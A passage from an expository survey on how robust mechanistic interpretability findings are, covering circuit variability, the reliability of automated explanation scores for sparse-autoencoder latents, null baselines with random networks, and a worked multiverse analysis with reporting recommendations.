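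The adversarially trained version had simpler representations by two measures. A sparse autoencoder of the same size reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error, and 26% fewer latents were active at the relevant positions. Its circuit was also smaller at some required levels of faithfulness, but not at others.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, normal training | Connections, adversarial training |
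|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

An analyst who required 70% would conclude that simpler representations went with a larger circuit. At 85% the analyst would see no difference, and at 95% would report a circuit an eighth of the size. The ties are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain sizes. Elimadi argues that anything below 85% is too unfaithful to call a circuit, which removes the reversal but leaves the jump between 85% and 90%. The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all six adversarially trained versions and in a further pair trained on another collection of text, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. However, the evidence comes from a single task, because the two main versions were not equally good at the other task Elimadi tried.

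### Whether different circuits do the same thing

This variation may not matter much. If a network has several interchangeable routes, two analysts may pick different ones and still describe the same computation. The best evidence for this view comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

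The circuits looked specialised: in the largest model, those from the same band had an average similarity of 0.385 and those from different bands 0.366, a small but statistically reliable gap. But the connections found for only one band did little that was specific to it. Adding them to the connections common to all bands helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. The conclusion also held at the neighbouring ACDC thresholds, which changed circuit size by a factor of two or three.

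A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and disabled components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the model. Their method found differences in both structure and function. However, the negative result comes mainly from one very simple task, with a less thorough repetition on subject-verb agreement.

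Mahale answers the objection by checking whether circuits get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but given their accuracy, almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This reply is weaker than it looks. The accuracy of Mahale's circuits rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, and 51% is about chance for a choice between two names. A third of the circuits have ten connections. If these perform at chance, their successes will be unrelated whatever mechanism they came from. For circuits that are right 95% of the time, kappa depends on a few errors, which may be close to random. By contrast, every circuit Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.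 The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method as well, so both could be right, the first about resampling and the second about settings.

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits by penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from an earlier one. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96, a similarity of 4.1%. Each gave the correct answer on every prompt with everything else set to zero. The overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so shared connections expected by chance.

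Without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starts had only 20 connections in common. Requiring a connection to appear in every run exaggerates the disagreement, as it does for latents. The average number of runs per connection is a better guide. Each run included about 987 connections, and together the runs included 6,560 different ones, so each of these appeared in only three runs on average.

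These circuits may share a core of connections, but part of that core appears only because the task mixes examples with the two names in different orders. When Chen and colleagues kept only the connections common to many circuits, 11 of them were enough for over 90% accuracy, and a chain of three gave 86.7%. When they barred those three from the search, they could no longer find a circuit above 80%. But when they split the task by name order, they found working circuits for each order that used none of the three. Rai and colleagues try to separate mixed cases like these by clustering the examples first.

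When the first of the two low-overlap circuits is removed, the network still has 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections, but its accuracy is 46%, no better than guessing. The two circuits are therefore not simply backups for each other. Either the few connections they share are essential or the rest of the network interferes. A search that adjusts thousands of on-off switches might also assemble a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the intact model does not. High accuracy in isolation therefore shows that a circuit can solve the task, but not that the model relies on it.

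Even if many circuits are equivalent, some claims still depend on which one a method finds. The claim that the model copies the word that followed the earlier occurrence can be true of every equivalent circuit, but the claim that it does this in its early layers can't be if one of those circuits runs mainly through the late layers.

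## How to test and report the robustness of a claim

Researchers still have to interpret a latent, whatever settings produced it. An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so they usually leave this to language models. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which the latent fires strongly and writes a sentence about what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses only that sentence to predict where the latent fires in other text. More accurate predictions give a higher score, which researchers use to call individual latents interpretable and to rank SAE designs.

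### How steady the explanation score is

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the score depends on the way researchers compute it. They took about 250 latents from an SAE on each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time:

- the source of the texts (two general web collections called the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, and computer code)
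- the random draw of ten example passages from the 100 on which the latent fired most strongly
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases).

The scorer stayed the same, and the score had four versions. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection measures how well the scorer separates passages where the latent fires from those where it doesn't. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can tell if the right tokens have been marked. Purity tests whether strong activations occur only where the concept is present.

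The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent gets the same score on every run, and about 0 if a latent's score on one run does not help predict its score on the next. The first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
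|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed most scores, but drawing new examples changed them almost completely. For latent 2208 in the Pythia SAE, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, so comparing the explanations would not have revealed that the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

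Low reliability across texts is less worrying, because a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the ten highest-scoring latents on the Pile and on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict, even though the two datasets are similar. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia, where 0.5 is chance, so their poor reliability may mean only that fuzzing measured very little.

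For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation, the texts for 38%, and the choice among three SAE designs for 2%. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 59% for the draw and less than 7% for the design.) Testing more latents would not average out all of this noise, because the draws also shifted the averages. Over 239 latents, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were −0.12, 0.08, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.52. If the noise were independent from latent to latent, these means would differ by only a few hundredths, so something that affected all the latents in a run must have changed between runs. The gap between the highest and lowest means is 2.7 standard deviations, while the largest gap between two SAE designs on this model was 0.44. A study that scores one SAE on one run and another on a second run could easily mistake such a shift for a better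 design.

van der Ben and colleagues propose that every study using these scores should report at least:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- the number of example passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an admission if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability.

For the last item, they suggest repeating the scoring with several draws. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top latents from two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. The list should also include the scorer, which they kept fixed but acknowledge can affect scores.

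### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A steady score can still be high for the wrong reason. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with a null baseline. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on versions of the same models with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. Another had every weight replaced with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. A third was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

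They also needed a control in which explanation should fail, so they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared again.

One study compared SAEs on trained and random versions of models by scoring 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the two versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored lower in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

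A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so a latent that fires on "plaintiff" has an explanation that is easy to write and correct. To look for such single-word latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way.

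Researchers interpret this result differently. The study's title suggests that explanation scores cannot distinguish learned features from artefacts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a high score does not establish what a latent means. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, which Heap and colleagues note is consistent with the wider gap they found between trained and random models at small sizes. Heap and colleagues also suggest a milder reading, that a random network preserves the sparse structure of its input and the SAE correctly describes this simple computation. They say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

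The milder reading seems right about the explanations, many of which are probably true. But a high score still does not show that the network learned the feature. Showing that requires a latent that does something its counterparts in a random network can't, such as recognising a contract clause that contains no legal vocabulary.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The baselines scored 0.87 on explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs; 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying text from a few latents; and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to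 the model's output.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still move. On Gemma-2-2B it had 73,728 starting directions in 2,304 dimensions. If these were spread evenly, the closest one to any given feature could move far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.67 with it, almost the 0.7 that many studies accept as a match. The baseline's success therefore shows that small adjustments can be very effective, not that learning is unnecessary. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test because they keep either the directions or the patterns of activation fixed.

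Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The SAEs had the right number of latents and L0, and they explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Which error each check catches

| Practice | Error it catches | What it can miss |
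|---|---|---|
| Sweeping the activation cutoff | A label that fits only the strongest responses | Inputs on which the latent is silent |
| A threshold-free measure | A cutoff chosen to flatter the result | Whether any single cutoff works well enough |
| Several widths | Taking one level of detail for the network's own | Mistakes common to SAEs of every width |
| Several sparsity levels | Absorption and mixed directions that appear at one L0 | A range of L0 values that is wrong throughout |
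| Several seeds | A latent that one run happened to produce | Wrong directions that every run learns |
| Held-out data | A latent or explanation that fits only the examples used to choose it | A bias in both sets of data |
| A causal test | A pattern that the network does not use | Other components that do the same job |
| A null baseline | A score that the method would give to almost anything | Errors that arise only in trained networks |
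| Preregistration | Choosing the settings or the test after seeing the results | A poor plan |

The best-known threshold-free measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random token belonging to the concept has a higher activation than a random token that doesn't, with ties counting as half. It can be misleading for rare concepts. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 10,000 tokens were medical, and a latent was active on 80 of them and on 120 others. Its AUC is about 0.90, even though most of the tokens that activate it are not medical. If false alarms became five times as common at every cutoff, the AUC would fall only to 0.89.

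The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall, would fall from about 0.60 to 0.37. AUPRC is the better choice for rare concepts, though its value depends on how common the concept is in the sample. A monitor also needs a specific cutoff, so precision and recall at that cutoff matter too.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies two sanity checks to 18 measures. One randomly deletes half of a concept's correct labels, as if the explanation were too narrow, and the other adds incorrect labels, as if it were too broad. A useful measure's score should drop in both cases. Correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which need no activation cutoff, passed, as did F1 and IoU, but AUC and recall did not.

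Scoring an explanation only on a latent's strongest passages and some random ones also failed. Van der Ben and colleagues computed detection, the most repeatable of their four scores, this way. A repeatable score can therefore still fail to identify a bad explanation.

Held-out data matters more as dictionaries grow. Suppose an unrelated latent has a one in 10,000 chance of passing a test for legal text by luck. An SAE with 16,384 such latents would contain about two that pass, and one with 262,144 would contain about 26. Each would have only a one in 10,000 chance of passing again on fresh text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends separate data for writing an explanation and for testing it.

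For the effect of the settings, Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, define

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

over all reasonable settings. Lower values mean that the result depends less on the settings. The formula also works for the five draws on Pythia, where it gives 3.4 for simulation and 0.03 for detection. However, the value depends on where the scale starts. Detection has a chance level of 0.5, and measuring from there raises its sensitivity from 0.03 to 0.15. One bad setting can also determine the result, and testing more settings can never narrow the gap between the highest and the lowest. A plot of all the results is more informative than this ratio alone.

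Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size would have to share 89% of their connections to reach 0.8, and the average in their experiments was 0.56. They ask researchers to report that a circuit falls short rather than discard it. Large circuits can reach 0.8 by chance, since two random selections of 90% of a network's connections would have a similarity of about 0.82. A report should therefore give the circuit's size and the overlap expected by chance alongside the score.

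Preregistration means writing down the settings, the test and the criterion for success before running the analysis. Mahale's study of circuits did this. Barez and colleagues' protocol begins with a similar step, in which researchers define the behaviour of interest and what would count as success.

### One claim in 81 specifications

Suppose a researcher wants to report that "this model has a feature for legal text". They plan a small multiverse analysis with three widths (16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents), three sparsity levels (an L0 of 50, 100 and 200), three activation cutoffs (zero, 10% and 30% of the latent's maximum) and three seeds. This gives 81 specifications but requires only 27 SAEs, since the researcher can apply all three cutoffs to each SAE.

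Before looking at any results, the researcher writes down the following plan:

1. Collect 2,000 passages. Half are statutes, contracts and judgments, including some with little legal vocabulary. The other half include newspaper reports of trials, which share much of that vocabulary. Use one half of each group to choose latents and the other half to test them.
2. In each specification, choose the latent with the highest F1 for legal passages. A latent detects a passage if it exceeds the cutoff on at least one token.
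3. Count the feature as found if, on the test passages, that latent detects at least 70% of the legal ones and at most 5% of the others. Setting it to zero wherever it exceeds the cutoff must also harm the model's predictions on legal text more than doing the same to any of 20 random latents that fire equally often.
4. If no single latent passes, repeat the test with a group of up to five. This helps to distinguish a feature that has split from one that is missing.
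5. Run the same search on SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If more than 5% of specifications pass the detection test there, the test is too easy.
6. Make the claim without qualification if at least 73 of the 81 specifications pass, and report that the method did not find the feature if eight or fewer do. Otherwise, state the settings on which the result depends.

These numbers are as arbitrary as any other thresholds, but they can't have been chosen to suit the results. Suppose the random copy passes the check and the main results are as follows.

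| Width | L0 of 50 | L0 of 100 | L0 of 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 25 of 27 |
| 65,536 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 21 of 27 |
| 262,144 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 27 |

The feature appears in 55 of the 81 specifications, or 68%, which gives a flip rate of 44%. As in any multiverse analysis, the 68% is not the probability that the claim is true, and the pattern of passes and failures is more useful. Most failures occur in the widest SAEs, especially at low L0, where one would expect splitting and absorption. Suppose also that, at that width, groups of up to five latents pass in 15 of the 18 specifications where a single latent failed.

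The researcher could then write: "In SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents, a single latent detected legal text and affected the model's predictions of it in 46 of 54 specifications. With 262,144 latents, a single latent did so in 9 of 27 specifications, and one to five latents did so in 24." An abstract could say that SAEs of moderate width usually have a latent for legal text and that wider ones usually split it into several. The results do not show that the network itself has exactly one such feature, as the original sentence implies. A researcher who had tried only the widest SAE at an L0 of 50 would also have been unjustified in saying that the network has none.

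If the failures had depended on the seed instead, the claim would have to be that only some training runs find the latent. Adding a linear probe, as in the first-letter study, would also be useful because a probe has no width or L0 and can show whether the activations contain information that every SAE missed.

### Cost, padded grids and the choice of detail

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE, so training 27 of that size would take nearly two weeks on the same processor. Public collections such as Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, its successor for the Gemma 3 models, can reduce the training needed. If a collection supplied all nine combinations of width and sparsity for one seed, the researcher would have to train only the 18 SAEs for the other two seeds. These would have to use the same data and training settings as the public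 ones, or differences in training could be mistaken for differences between seeds.

Another way to save money is to start from the middle setting and change one thing at a time, which requires seven SAEs instead of 27. In the invented results, though, this would never test the widest dictionary at the lowest L0, where the feature disappears completely. Explanation scores are cheaper to repeat. For the five draws on Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues made 5,970 calls to a language model, which took about six hours. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation may be too expensive for very large studies, so it makes sense to spend the most on claims that other work will rely on.

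Poorly chosen settings would distort this grid too. Adding an SAE width of 64 latents to the legal example would probably add 27 failures and lower the share of passes from 68% to 51%. An author who wants a robust result can also raise the share by choosing favorable settings. Replacing the widest SAEs with some of about 20,000 latents might raise it from 68% to 88%.

Researchers can help readers apply their own judgement by justifying each setting in advance and publishing the results for every combination. A reader who accepts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that SAEs with low L0 mix features could ignore the column for an L0 of 50, leaving 42 passes out of 54, or 78%. Researchers can also fairly exclude SAEs for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as very poor reconstruction, if they set the rule beforehand.

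One could object that a finer or coarser dictionary is a legitimate choice, so a latent that splits has not failed any test. A lawyer might want separate latents for contracts and criminal law, while someone filtering a dataset needs only one for legal text. Joshi and colleagues hold a version of this view, in which what an interpreter can discover depends on how they can interact with a model, just as two iron filings look the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

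This is a good reason not to treat every split as instability, and it is why the plan above tests groups of latents. But it does not justify dismissing contradictions, such as one setting pointing to legal text and another to capital letters. The defence is also stronger if the researcher chose the level of detail before seeing which level gave the more interesting result.

### Matching claims to evidence, and checking them later

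A result that holds at every setting still supports only certain claims. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

| Evidence about the latent | What it supports | What it does not yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A written explanation predicts where the latent fires | The latent goes with legal text in this sample | The model uses the latent |
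| Zeroing the latent harms predictions on legal text | This intervention has this effect on these passages | The latent is the only mechanism, or works the same way on other text |
| Zeroing it changes the next word in one particular contract | It made a difference in that case | It would do so in other contracts |

The third rung is in one way easier to reach for a neural network than for a patient, since a researcher can run the same input again with a single activation changed. But this doesn't establish what the latent represents. It might respond to the formal language that usually accompanies legal text rather than to legal text itself, and zeroing it would have the same effect under either description. To separate the two, the researcher needs formal passages that aren't legal and legal passages that are informal.

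Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The paper proposes an online platform where researchers can keep reviewing a finding after publication and post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper of their own. Guidelines would develop from practices that prove useful there, and a tracking system would record which claims depend on which evidence. If the legal-text latent turned out to be an artefact, anyone could then see which circuits had used it.

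Their draft guidelines include running a method on null baselines to confirm that its scores drop. For SAE latents, they recommend checking recall and using interventions to test whether absorption explains the misses. MIAME, a biology standard for the minimum information that researchers should report about gene-activity experiments, is a precedent. The platform is only a proposal, and it would need many people to do unpaid checking that currently earns little credit. Lan and colleagues also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A study could report every item that van der Ben and colleagues ask for and still use a score that an untrained network would pass.
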